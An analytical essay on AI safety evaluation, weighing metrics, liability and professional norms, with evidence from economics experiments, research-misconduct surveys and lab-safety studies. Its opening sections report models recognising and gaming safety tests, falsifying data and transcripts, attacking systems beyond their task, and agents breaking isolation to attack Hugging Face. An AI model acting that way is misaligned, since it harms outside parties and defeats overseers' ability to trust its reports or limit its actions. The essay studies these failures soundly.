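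In 2025, the evaluation group Apollo Research worked with OpenAI on training models not to take covert actions, such as withholding information they should disclose. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that OpenAI's model o3 took covert actions in 13.0% of trials before this training and 0.4% after it, across 26 evaluations. The share of cases in which o3 wrote that it was being tested also rose, from 2.3% to 4.5%, and the researchers thought this probably explained part of the improvement. Apollo Research warned that a model could appear well behaved when it had "merely understood the purpose of the evaluation".

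OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes tests of a model released in September 2026, reports much higher percentages. Apollo found that at one high setting for reasoning effort, Astra wrote in 41.1% of samples that it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo had only three days for its work, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment, meaning how far the model behaves as its developers intend.

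OpenAI tried to make a more realistic test by replaying 54,218 tasks its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, with another model simulating the software tools. Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original work the figure was 0.76%. The simulation was evidently much closer to ordinary use than Apollo's tests, but Astra could still sometimes tell the difference. Chinese models have the same problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that they had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

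A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites an outside evaluator that thought the problem serious enough to decline to issue an assessment, because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation.

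*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compares how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations during real use. The test measured whether a model would respect a warning or try to get round it. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). If the comparison is sound, the test made the models look more dangerous than they were.

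Success depended on what a model thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when their reasoning correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings, but in 22.8% when they supposed it was resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the wording. Telling models only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose raised their scores substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered them. The study covered only six models, and the match between test and real use was approximate. Even so, it suggests that a safety score can partly measure how well a model guesses what the tester wants.

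A later model may respond more directly to the presence of a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative forum post based on a couple of days' work, describes a task that Claude Fable 5.2 could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% with one added sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The result comes from a single task, so it may not apply more widely.

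In July 2026 AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools, went much further to find out how a test worked. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with many agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both research organisations, to investigate. They published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

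The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked more than to steal the answers. Many of the agents could not complete their tasks as intended because of mistakes in the evaluation. They also expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer, as well as whether it was right. OpenAI had apparently built no such check, but the agents spent a great deal of effort on ways to defeat it, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators assessed contained passages that the agents had falsified, all of them minor.

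Wijk and colleagues' conclusion about motives is provisional, because they had to rely heavily on AI to read the enormous volume of material and some of the activity was missing from their data. If the conclusion is right, the incident is an extreme case of what Goodhart and Campbell described. The usual remedy for gaming is a stricter check, but here merely expecting one gave the agents another target to attack. An auditor who relied on the agents' own records could also have been misled.

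### Premise 4: rare disasters leave too little data

Even if the model does not recognise the test, the staff are honest and the metric is exactly right, testers who run the model N times without a failure cannot conclude that it never fails.

Let p be the true chance of failure in each trial, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)^N. To be 95% confident, the testers must rule out every value of p that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance of occurring. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

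(1 − p)^N = 0.05

If a system has a probability p of failing in each independent trial, its chance of getting through N trials without a failure is (1 − p)^N. For small p, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so testers who see no failures can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/N. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure. NASA's 24 safe shuttle flights could not rule out a risk of about 12% per flight.

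For Astra's system card, OpenAI graded misbehaviour in 54,218 replayed tasks from 0 to 4, reserving 4 for actions that were part of a broader misaligned plan. None received a 4. By the same calculation, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000, which would mean about 55 such cases a day if customers gave the model a million similar tasks daily. The true figure may well be zero, but this test could not show that. The test also counted only misbehaviour that the monitoring system could detect, mostly from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating.

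Small tests can easily miss rare failures. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. An evaluator who stopped after 500 runs would have had about a 43% chance of seeing no falsification.

AI developers are arguably much better placed than NASA to measure rare failures. A company can run a short software test three million times, which NASA could never have done with shuttle launches. It can focus those runs on hard cases by giving the model strong temptations to misbehave. It can also count near misses, which are more common than disasters. In the replayed tasks, Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73, which is useful evidence that Astra, the newer model, is better behaved.

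Extra trials help only if they are independent and resemble the situations that matter, which is difficult to arrange. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked internet targets outside its assigned task. It did so in 60 of 499 trials when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly, a difference of about 30 times. More trials with one set of instructions would not have revealed the rate under the other. Trials that share a flaw the model can recognise are also not independent, so they can all mislead in the same way.

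Near misses are useful to the extent that people know how they relate to disasters. Airlines have long records of both, but AI developers have few severe accidents from which to estimate how many severity-3 incidents occur per catastrophe, or whether reducing those incidents also reduces catastrophes. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

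### What can be said for metrics

The objections weaken the premises, but the premises still show that good scores alone cannot establish that a developer is safe. It does not follow that professional norms would do better. Outsiders cannot verify norms directly, and a tester who has stopped caring can describe her standards as warmly as one who still holds them. In Gujarat, by contrast, a second technician could repeat a suspicious reading. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) makes the basic case for measurement: "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it."

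Measurements are also more convincing as comparisons between models than as proof that one model is safe, and these comparisons provide information that a tester's good character cannot. In a test that OpenAI built after Astra had finished training, Sol tried to get round a restriction in 64% of attempts at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra did so in 19%. After the July incident, the company gave models very hard cybersecurity tasks and planted opportunities to cheat by attacking systems outside the task. At the same setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none. Evaluation awareness could account for some of these differences. But in the replayed tasks, Astra still received about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol when OpenAI excluded every case where either model's reasoning showed signs of it.

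Another defence is for regulators to withhold exactly what they will measure. Bevan and Hood compared this to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are, but not which ones are switched on or what speed will trigger them. A regulator could publish the general standard and how it chooses its tests, keep the tests secret until afterwards, and make random visits. Bevan and Hood also favoured talking to staff in person, because they often tip off inspectors about problems that would not appear in the statistics. They thought an inspector might have learned of the high death rate among children after heart surgery at a Bristol hospital, where staff were distressed by it.

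Keeping a test secret stops a company's staff from preparing a model for the questions, but the model can still recognise an artificial situation it has not seen before, for example because the simulated tools give inconsistent answers, as Infobae reported. A secret test is also harder for the public and other scientists to criticise, so outsiders have to place more trust in the regulator. Tip-offs from staff can be useful, but they depend on someone at the company being worried enough to speak.

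Making companies pay for the harm they cause avoids the need for an indicator, so no outsider has to decide which scores are acceptable. If a company expects to pay for any disaster, it has a reason to use everything its staff know, including misgivings that no regulator has thought to measure. Gaming the tests would gain the company little, because a high score would not undo the harm it has to pay for.

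Liability is a form of outside control, but it is not a metric, so a regime that included it would not rest on metrics alone. It also works poorly for the worst cases. Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million, but a company worth $50 billion can pay at most that much, so its expected loss is only $50,000. It would have little financial reason to spend $1 million to remove the risk. Insurance requirements could narrow that gap, but an insurer would have to estimate the risk and would probably ask for metrics. Victims would also have to trace the harm to a particular model, and if courts required proof of carelessness, much of the evidence would have to come from what the company's own staff had noticed and written down.

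## Whether control weakens or strengthens professional motivation

In the example of the safety researcher with 40 hours to divide, the bonus did not change how much she wanted to do all her work properly. Many psychologists and some economists think that bonuses, penalties and close supervision can crowd out a person's wish to do a job well. If the effect is large, a regulator who threatens a laboratory where people already test carefully could improve its records but make its testing worse.

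Economists call a person's own reasons for doing something, such as pride or a sense of duty, intrinsic motivation. Extrinsic motivation comes from other people's rewards and penalties. The economist Bruno Frey argued in the 1990s that outside pressure can weaken intrinsic motivation, but can also strengthen it in some conditions, which he called crowding in. His argument departs from the usual assumption that the two kinds of motivation add up, so that a fine gives a conscientious person one more reason to behave well.

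### Why a penalty might backfire

People can infer from a reward or penalty what the person responsible for it thinks of them. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) models situations in which a manager, teacher or parent knows more than the person doing a task about the task or about that person. If a manager offers a bonus, the worker may infer that the task is unpleasant or that the manager doubts her ability. In the model, the bonus can raise her effort slightly while it lasts but reduce her effort later, because she keeps her lower opinion of the task or herself after the money stops. An AI tester whose manager starts recording her screen might likewise conclude that the manager thinks she cheats, or that her colleagues cheat.

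A penalty can also change what it means to break a rule. Someone who breaks an unwritten rule lets somebody down. If the rule carries a fixed fine, they may feel that paying it settles the matter and stop seeing the rule as a duty.

Rewards can have a related effect. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, traced it to reputation and self-respect. People do good partly to show others, and themselves, what kind of people they are. Suppose an AI company paid its researchers $5,000 for every danger they reported. Colleagues could no longer tell whether a researcher who filed a report was worried or wanted the money, and she might not be sure herself. If researchers cared more about earning their colleagues' respect than about the $5,000, the company would get fewer reports.

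Even if a penalty weakens someone's motivation, it still deters her to some extent, so the result depends on which effect is larger. Suppose a tester would gain 10 units by cutting a test short, in time saved and a happier manager, but would lose 12 in self-respect. She therefore tests carefully. The company then announces a penalty of 20 for cutting tests short and has a 10% chance of detecting it, so the expected penalty is 2. If the announcement offends her so much that she would now lose only 7 in self-respect, she expects to lose 9 in total and gain 10, so she cuts the test short.

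In general, a penalty reduces the total cost of breaking a rule if

n₀ − n₁ > p × F

Here n₀ and n₁ are the loss of self-respect before and after the announcement, p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty. If the company could detect half of all skimped tests, the expected penalty would be 10 and the tester would keep testing carefully despite feeling insulted. At a 10% chance of detection, the careful tester starts cutting tests short after the announcement, while a colleague who never had more than 3 units of self-respect at stake cuts them short both before and after it.

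These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the danger is greatest in work that outsiders find hardest to observe. Because p is lowest there, a penalty deters little, and even a modest loss of motivation could outweigh the deterrent effect.

### Reliability and shared values

Sitkin and Roth (1993), in *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic “Remedies” for Trust/Distrust*, tried to explain why organisations that use contracts and formal procedures to restore trust often fail. They argued that formal rules address only doubts about whether someone will do a particular task reliably, not doubts about whether that person's values are compatible with one's own.

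Sitkin and Roth's case was how organisations treated employees with HIV/AIDS. An employer could write a policy on whether such an employee was fit to work, but on their theory the policy would not reassure colleagues who thought his values were alien to theirs. The same would apply to an AI developer after a scandal. A new audit might persuade a regulator that the company now runs its tests as it says. But the audit would not show whether the company would hold back a dangerous model that had passed them all, because that depends on what the company's leaders care about.

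Some rules coordinate work without expressing suspicion. Lumineau (2017) distinguished the parts of a contract that control the other party from the parts that coordinate the work, and treated distrust as distinct from a lack of trust. A safety framework could contain both controlling and coordinating rules. Testers would probably welcome a rule that they must receive the final version of a model three weeks before release, because it helps them plan. If another rule required security staff to search the testers' messages for leaks, the testers might well see it as an accusation.

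### An experiment with a minimum contribution

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested whether people resent control. They paired students as a principal and an agent, in effect an employer and an employee. The agent had 120 points, worth money, and could give any number of them to the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent decided, the principal could require a minimum or leave the choice free.

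A selfish agent would give nothing unless forced, and then only the minimum, so a principal who expected selfishness should always impose a minimum. But when the possible minimum was 5 points, agents gave an average of about 25 if the principal left them free and 12 if the principal imposed it. When it was 10 points, they gave about 23 if free and 17.5 if controlled. A minimum of 20 made little difference to the average. The lowest minimum reduced giving the most, as the formula above would suggest, because it offended generous agents while extracting very little from selfish ones.

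Later results were less striking. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 points four times, with 476 students in all. They largely confirmed that some agents give less under control, but the loss was usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of forcing the others to give something. On this evidence, a principal who ignored agents' resentment of control would not usually do much worse.

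Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave students Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire, which described workplaces and asked how motivated the students would be in each. The students' answers resembled those in the original study, but their behaviour in the game did not. To investigate, the researchers ran the game with another 228 students, who received a flat fee whatever they chose. In this version, the harm from control significantly outweighed the benefit. People may therefore overstate how much control would demotivate them when their answers don't affect their earnings. If AI researchers told a regulator that inspections would ruin their morale, the regulator should take the warning seriously but discount it somewhat.

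### Fines for late parents

The best-known evidence that a penalty can backfire comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of parents collecting their children from ten private day care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to fine parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for being at least ten minutes late. For comparison, a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Twelve weeks after introducing the fine, the six centres dropped it without explanation.

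The six centres averaged 8 late pick-ups per centre per week before the fine, about 16 while it was in force and nearly 19 in the four weeks after it ended. The four centres that never had a fine averaged 10, about 9 and about 8 in the same three periods.

Gneezy and Rustichini modelled an explanation for this result that does not require parents to feel less guilty about being late. Readers usually assume that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting and stopped feeling guilty once they could pay. In the model, the explanation is what parents learn about the owner. The contract did not specify what would happen if parents were late, so a parent might have worried that the owner would expel the child after several late pick-ups. Some owners would do this and others would not, and parents cannot tell which kind they have. An owner who responds with a small fine shows that she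 is the mild kind. Parents then test how late they can be, find that nothing worse happens, and remember this after the fine is removed.

If the fine destroyed a sense of duty, lawmakers regulating AI should worry about any financial penalty for breaking safety rules, but if it only revealed how mild the punishment was, their concern should be small maximum penalties. A very large developer that had feared something worse from California might even be reassured by SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, though it could still face lawsuits.

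*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) recorded each family's lateness in a follow-up at ten centres. Lateness again rose after the fine was introduced and did not fall when it ended. The families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness most. This fits slightly better with the idea that parents learned they could get away with coming late than with the idea that the fine weakened their sense of duty. If it had weakened their sense of duty, the punctual families would probably have changed most, because they presumably had the strongest sense of duty to lose. But some punctual parents may have had no reason to come late, whatever the fine.

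In *Is a fine still a price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) got different results. They described the day-care situation to people in an online survey and asked what they would do, then ran a similar survey about reporting income for tax. In both, fines led people to say they would break the rule less, and they went back to their original answers when the fine ended. The researchers found very little sign that fines crowded out social motives. As they acknowledged, a survey is not a field experiment, and respondents did not actually have to leave work early to collect a child.

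A real fine also worked in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that runs 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, reported that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, the first year of the penalty. Before introducing it, the town set up a working group that included parents. Officials emphasised the trouble lateness caused staff more than the cost of lateness, which was only about €9,000 a year. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude the child as a last resort.

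Deschamps and Pénin thought that these features protected parents' sense of duty and may even have strengthened it. They compared one year with the next in a single town, so other factors may have contributed, and nobody can tell which feature mattered most. The threat of exclusion could explain the result without any effect on conscience, because parents knew they risked something worse than a fine. Parents in Asnières were also unusually punctual to begin with. Deschamps and Pénin estimated that these parents were late on about 0.6% of occasions, compared with nearly 5% in the Haifa centres before the fine.

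Deschamps and Pénin also explained why failing to punish can weaken a norm. Most parents came on time partly because they believed that others did. A parent who regularly saw others arrive late without consequence might stop making the effort, and staff who felt that parents did not respect their time might care less about their work. Watching a careless colleague win promotion could discourage a careful AI tester in the same way. A penalty for carelessness might confirm to her that the company meant what it said about safety.

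### Officials, employees and surgeons

Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, studied professionals doing skilled work, unlike the parents and students discussed above. They combined independent engineers' assessments of how close 4,700 Nigerian government projects were to completion with a survey of how the responsible organisations managed their staff. Most of the projects involved construction, such as roads and buildings. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their work, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed less.

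This is what we would expect if monitoring crowded out motivation, but other explanations are possible. Ministers may impose more monitoring on an organisation because its projects are failing, or give more freedom to officials who have already proved competent. Monitoring may also slow a project by adding paperwork, even if staff are as motivated as before.

Rasul and Rogger measured project completion, which also limits what their study can show about safety. An unfinished road is a failure, and everyone involved ought to want it finished. AI companies already have strong reasons to finish and release their models. A regulator wants to know whether autonomy makes staff more willing to stop a release, which completion rates don't measure.

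Tyler and Blader (2005) asked more directly why people follow rules at work. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence*, they compared a command-and-control approach, which relies on outside forces such as surveillance, with a self-regulatory one, in which employees follow rules because they want to. On this view, employees want to follow rules if they think that the rule-makers have the right to set them and that the company's values match their own. In both of Tyler and Blader's studies, these judgements influenced rule-following more than the prospect of detection and punishment did. In related work, Tyler traced the judgements mainly to whether employees thought the company's procedures were fair.

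The comparison relied on existing differences between employees, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. Liking her job may lead an employee both to think well of her managers and to report that she obeys them. The rules were also the employer's own. A researcher who shares her company's values might carefully follow both its testing procedures and its rule against telling outsiders about a danger. Fair treatment may strengthen her compliance with both, but the public would benefit only from her following the testing procedures.

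The evidence from surgeons is more helpful to anyone who wants measurement and professional pride to work together. Pennsylvania introduced public report cards on the quality of heart surgery. These were expected to work through competition, with patients choosing better surgeons and the others improving to win them back. But patients seldom look up such reports, as the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton noted in its account of research by the economist Jonathan Kolstad.

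Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, separated two ways a performance report could affect surgeons. It could change patient demand, and therefore profits, and surgeons could learn from it how their performance compared with their peers'. Surgeons' response to new information about their performance that was unrelated to demand was four times as large as their response to the profit incentive. If they had cared only about money, they would not have responded to that information at all.

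Surgeons may still care about money despite this ratio, because they stood to gain or lose little income from the reports if few patients read them. A surgeon's private wish to do well is also hard to separate from embarrassment in front of colleagues, who could read the reports too. But professional norms rely on both kinds of motive, and neither works if surgeons wrongly believe that their results are as good as everyone else's. In this case, measurement supplemented surgeons' pride by giving them a reason to think they had fallen short of a standard they already held.

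The English star ratings were also public measurements, yet they led some hospitals and ambulance services to falsify their figures. A likely reason for the difference is that English managers could lose their jobs over a bad rating, which gave them a strong reason to cheat. A surgeon who wants to know how good she is gains nothing by falsifying her own death rate, although she might do so if the hospital used it to set her pay.

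### When control helps, and whether AI researchers are different

Control is most likely to do harm when it falls on people who were already behaving well, barely deters the others and implies that nobody trusts anyone. Small fixed fines for hidden offences have all of these faults. Control is more likely to support professional motivation if the people subject to it think it is fair and can see that it protects something they care about. It also helps if it shows them how well they are doing, and if those who comply can see that others do not profit from cheating. The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Explanation and consultation accompanied a successful fine in one French town, but nobody has isolated their effect. The evidence on surgeons covers only one type of operation in one state.

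Who exercises the control may also matter. Frey expected monitoring to do more damage in a close personal relationship than in a distant one, because people see it as a breach of trust only if they thought they were trusted. If so, an AI researcher would resent an inspection by state officials less than the same inspection by her manager. But she usually experiences laws through her manager, so the effect of a law such as SB 53 on her depends on whether her manager responds by giving her more time to test or more forms to fill in.

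AI researchers have far more money at stake than the students in the experiments, and a professional reputation to protect. It isn't clear how these differences change the effect of control on motivation. A fine that insults a student could be too small for a highly paid researcher to notice, and so could a bonus. But if she owns shares in the company, a delayed release might cost her more than any fine would, and she may already think of her job partly in financial terms. If money has already displaced her professional motivation, control cannot crowd it out, so a regulator has less to fear from imposing penalties and also less to gain from appealing to her conscience.

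Surgeons are the closest comparison, because they too are well paid, have scarce skills and care what their peers think. But a heart surgeon repeats the same operation many times and soon learns whether the patient lived, whereas a safety tester usually works in a team on a model unlike the last one and may never learn whether she missed something. A report card for testers would need a substitute for the death rate, such as how many faults they find in a model where someone else has deliberately hidden some.

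AI researchers get quick, public and comparable results on how capable their models are. If they respond to measurement as the surgeons did, those results will make them prouder of building capable models. A laboratory that wants them to take the same pride in safety will then have to give them equally clear evidence of how well they are protecting people.

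## How researchers' norms affect compliance with rules

A laboratory that measures how well its researchers protect people still depends on them to run the tests carefully and report the results honestly. Scientists in other fields make similar choices, usually with nobody watching, and there is more evidence about how they behave than about AI researchers. The evidence comes from a large Dutch survey on misconduct and from sociologists who spent years observing how American university laboratories dealt with safety rules.

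### Norms and the fear of detection

Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, tried to survey every academic researcher in the Netherlands, and 6,813 completed the questionnaire. They asked whether respondents had fabricated or falsified data or results in the previous three years, and how often they had engaged in 11 questionable practices, which are less serious than fraud but still make research less reliable. They also measured respondents' commitment to scientific norms and their expectation of being caught, so that they could compare these two reasons for behaving well.

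People rarely admit to fraud, even anonymously. For the questions about it, the researchers therefore used randomised response, a method in which chance partly decides what each person answers. In a simple version, every respondent privately rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a one answers yes and anyone who rolls a six answers no, whatever the truth, while everyone else answers honestly. Nobody who reads a yes can tell whether it is a confession. If a share π of respondents have committed fraud, the expected share of yes answers is

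1/6 + (4/6) × π

If 20% of people answer yes, π is 5%. The method protects individuals and still produces an estimate for the group, but the die adds noise that makes the estimate less precise.

Gopalakrishna and colleagues estimated that 8.3% of respondents had fabricated or falsified something at least once. About half (51.3%) said they frequently engaged in at least one questionable practice.

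The researchers used odds ratios to show which attitudes were associated with misconduct. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a chance of 8.3% corresponds to odds of 0.083/0.917, or about 0.09. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. Here it compares people who are one standard deviation apart on a given scale but alike in everything else the researchers measured.

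Fraud was less likely among researchers who were more committed to scientific norms (odds ratio 0.79) and among those who more strongly expected reviewers to detect bad practice (0.62). If the chance of fraud started at 8.3%, a one-standard-deviation increase in commitment to norms would go with a chance of about 6.7%, and the same increase in expectation of detection with a chance of about 5.3%.

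These figures are too imprecise to establish that fear of detection matters more than conscience, although they seem to point that way. The 95% interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.63 to 1.00 for norms and from 0.44 to 0.88 for detection. The two ranges overlap a great deal, and the range for norms extends to 1, which would mean no relationship.

Researchers more committed to norms also engaged in fewer questionable practices, with an odds ratio of 0.88 and a much narrower interval than for fraud (0.83 to 0.93). Expected detection by reviewers made no visible difference (0.99). Pressure to publish was associated with more questionable practice (1.22, with an interval of 1.14 to 1.30), enough to raise a 51% chance to about 56%. Oddly, expected detection was related only to fraud, although the questions about detection concerned questionable practices.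 If fear of reviewers kept people honest, it should have reduced those practices first.

The problems that might arise in a release decision are also more like questionable practices than fraud. The testers in the earlier example could mislead others just by leaving out the sessions in which the model remarked that the task looked like a test, without inventing the score of 17. In the Dutch survey, 17% of researchers said they frequently failed to report enough of a study's flaws and limitations, and 14.5% said they frequently kept inadequate notes. An auditor who checked only the score would not notice either problem.

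*Prevalence of responsible research practices among academics in The Netherlands* (Gopalakrishna, Wicherts and colleagues, 2022) used the same survey and found that norms and mentoring were also associated with good practice, while pressure to publish was associated with less of it. Researchers followed some standards far more than others. While 99% usually cited other people's work properly, only 43% usually registered their study plans in advance, a much newer expectation that makes it harder to hide an inconvenient result.

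### How much the survey can show

The relationship between researchers' norms and their conduct may partly reflect a wish to look good. Someone with that wish will claim both high standards and few lapses, so the two would be linked even if standards had no effect. Randomised response reduces this problem for fraud, but the evidence for norms is most precise for questionable practices, which the researchers asked about directly.

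Cause and effect could also run the other way. Researchers who fabricate data and get away with it learn that reviewers miss things, so misconduct may lower their expectation of being caught. Researchers who break rules may also come to think less of those rules.

It is also unclear whom the respondents represent. The survey team could calculate a response rate only for the eight institutions that supported the survey. At those institutions, 21% of the people invited were eligible and opened the questionnaire, and some of them did not finish it. If people who care little about research integrity ignored the invitation, misconduct is more common than the survey suggests, but nobody knows how their absence affects the odds ratios.

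Respondents scored an average of 6.1 out of 7 for their own commitment to scientific norms, but rated their peers at 4.2. The first score measures which standards people endorse and the second how far they think others live up to them, so the difference is not necessarily due to vanity. The gap matters even if respondents are too cynical about their colleagues, because a researcher who thinks her rivals cut corners may see less reason to be careful. Deschamps and Pénin similarly thought that parents in Asnières came on time partly because they believed that others did. Respondents who thought better of their peers reported fewer questionable practices, but not less fraud.

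Researchers' norms can also differ from their profession's written code. Pet, Tijdink and colleagues (2026), in *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices*, asked 332 PhD candidates at Leiden University to rate the standards in the Dutch code of conduct without reading the code first. The candidates found most of the standards clear and relevant, but their views on the seriousness of breaches often differed from the code's. Many considered breaches of the standards on ethics approval and authorship to be misconduct, although these are minor shortcomings under the code. When asked to name important practices themselves, the candidates mostly mentioned honesty and transparency. They rarely mentioned independence, which testers under commercial pressure particularly need.

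### Which safety rules scientists took seriously

Scientists made the rule against fabricating data themselves. Safety rules usually come from governments, so they are a harder test of whether professional norms improve compliance.

In *Co-Opting Regulation*, Evans and Silbey (2021) describe 17 months of observation in an American university laboratory that studied cancer and blood diseases. They identified 33 recurring safety practices and sorted them by what the scientists thought was at risk: their bodies, the environment, the experiment, or the trust among colleagues that lets people share equipment and techniques. The regulations covered bodies and the environment. The scientists acknowledged those dangers but worried more about ruined experiments and unreliable colleagues.

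The scientists consistently followed the fifteen practices that guarded against all four dangers, and expected everyone else to. One of these practices, required by law, was signing a logbook when using radioactive material. A researcher found a radioactive spill in an oven that he let others use, and saw that nobody had signed the log since his own last entry. He emailed the whole laboratory, and several people began wearing radiation badges that they normally left off. The person responsible came forward and had to retrain. The radioactivity was low, and the senior scientist said the carelessness worried him more than the spill itself. The log exists to help the university and the authorities trace radioactive material, but the scientists valued it as a way to find out whom they could trust.

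They were just as strict about a virus that could infect humans. Anyone about to work with it had to put a sign on the door and announce it to the room. If colleagues did not nod, the person repeated the announcement.

Regulations required lab coats for most tasks, but experienced scientists wore them only for work they considered especially dangerous, partly as a signal to others to keep away. They made fun of people who always wore coats, and a standing joke was that coats are for when you are cold. Yet they expected novices to wear them more often than they did themselves.

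The scientists had the lowest opinion of rules such as the fire regulation that required 18 inches of clear space above the shelves. Before each yearly inspection, the senior scientist checked the shelves with a ruler marked at 18 inches, and afterwards they gradually filled up again. But he thought more frequent inspections would make people tidy up more often.

Where no regulation applied, the laboratory developed its own rules and techniques. People had to speak to one of two experienced colleagues before they could start using the virus workstation. The official instructions for phenol, a toxic solvent, were to keep it tightly closed, with no guidance on how to do so while adding it to dozens of tubes. A technician learned to open and close each tube with two fingers so quickly that little vapour escaped.

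Evans and Silbey concluded that professional norms support a regulation when it protects something the profession already values. Their evidence fits this conclusion well, but the reasoning may be circular, because they relied on the scientists to say which dangers each practice addressed, and people may find more reasons for a rule they already take seriously. They studied only one laboratory, and did not measure whether following rules selectively led to fewer accidents there than strict obedience would have.

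Concern for colleagues could also work against outside control. Members of the laboratory often cleaned up spills without calling the university's safety staff, who might have closed the laboratory temporarily. A call would also have shown everyone that the person who caused the spill couldn't deal with it. A regulator who counted reported spills would have thought the laboratory safer than it was.

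The scientists may have been right about coats for most of their own work, but such judgements can be fatally wrong. In December 2008 Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old technician at the University of California, Los Angeles, was transferring a chemical that ignites in air. It spilled and burned through her sweater. She was not wearing a lab coat, and died 18 days later. *Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2022) recounts that inspectors had told the professor in charge two months before the accident that people in his laboratory were not wearing lab coats, but nobody had checked that he fixed the problem.

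### Professors whom nobody wanted to correct

A university could punish a professor who ignores a safety warning. *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (Huising and Silbey, 2013) explains why this seldom happened at one research university, which it calls Eastern. Federal inspectors had recorded over 3,000 violations at Eastern, almost all of them minor, but nobody could tell the inspectors who was responsible for what. To settle the case, the university agreed to build a new safety management system that included consequences for people who broke the rules.

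Its staff spent hundreds of hours negotiating what those consequences should be. On paper, responsibility ran from each professor up through the department head to the university's senior administrators. At one meeting, a facilities coordinator described how he thought it would work in practice. A safety representative would take a problem to the professor, who would say "don't bother me". The representative would then tell the department's safety coordinator, who would try the professor and get the same answer, as would the department head after that. The head would then refer the matter to a committee. Huising and Silbey point out that the committee is made up of other professors, who don't want to be bothered either.

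The university had a committee that could impose serious penalties, but the head of radiation protection recalled only three deliberate violations reaching it in more than 25 years. Most problems may not have needed to go to the committee, since staff could correct an unlabelled jar by talking to someone. But a professor who knew this history had little reason to fear formal penalties.

Before the audit that would decide whether the university had kept its agreement, the safety staff ran a practice audit on professors they expected to do badly. This showed them how bad the answers would be and made it less likely that the same professors would be in the official sample. The official audit found full compliance because the system was well designed, although many professors knew little about it. An auditor who examined only an AI developer's procedures could similarly miss how little its researchers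 knew about them.

Inspection records from a large research university suggest that the most powerful professors were the least compliant. Basbug and colleagues analysed 5,057 violations in 236 laboratories there between 2006 and 2010. Professors with tenure, whose jobs are secure, had about 2.9 more violations a year than those without it, after accounting for laboratory size and publications. The average was 6.6 violations a year. When the researchers also accounted for research funding, the difference was no longer significant, but funding was. They estimated that a doubling of a professor's funding was associated with about 0.5 more violations a year.

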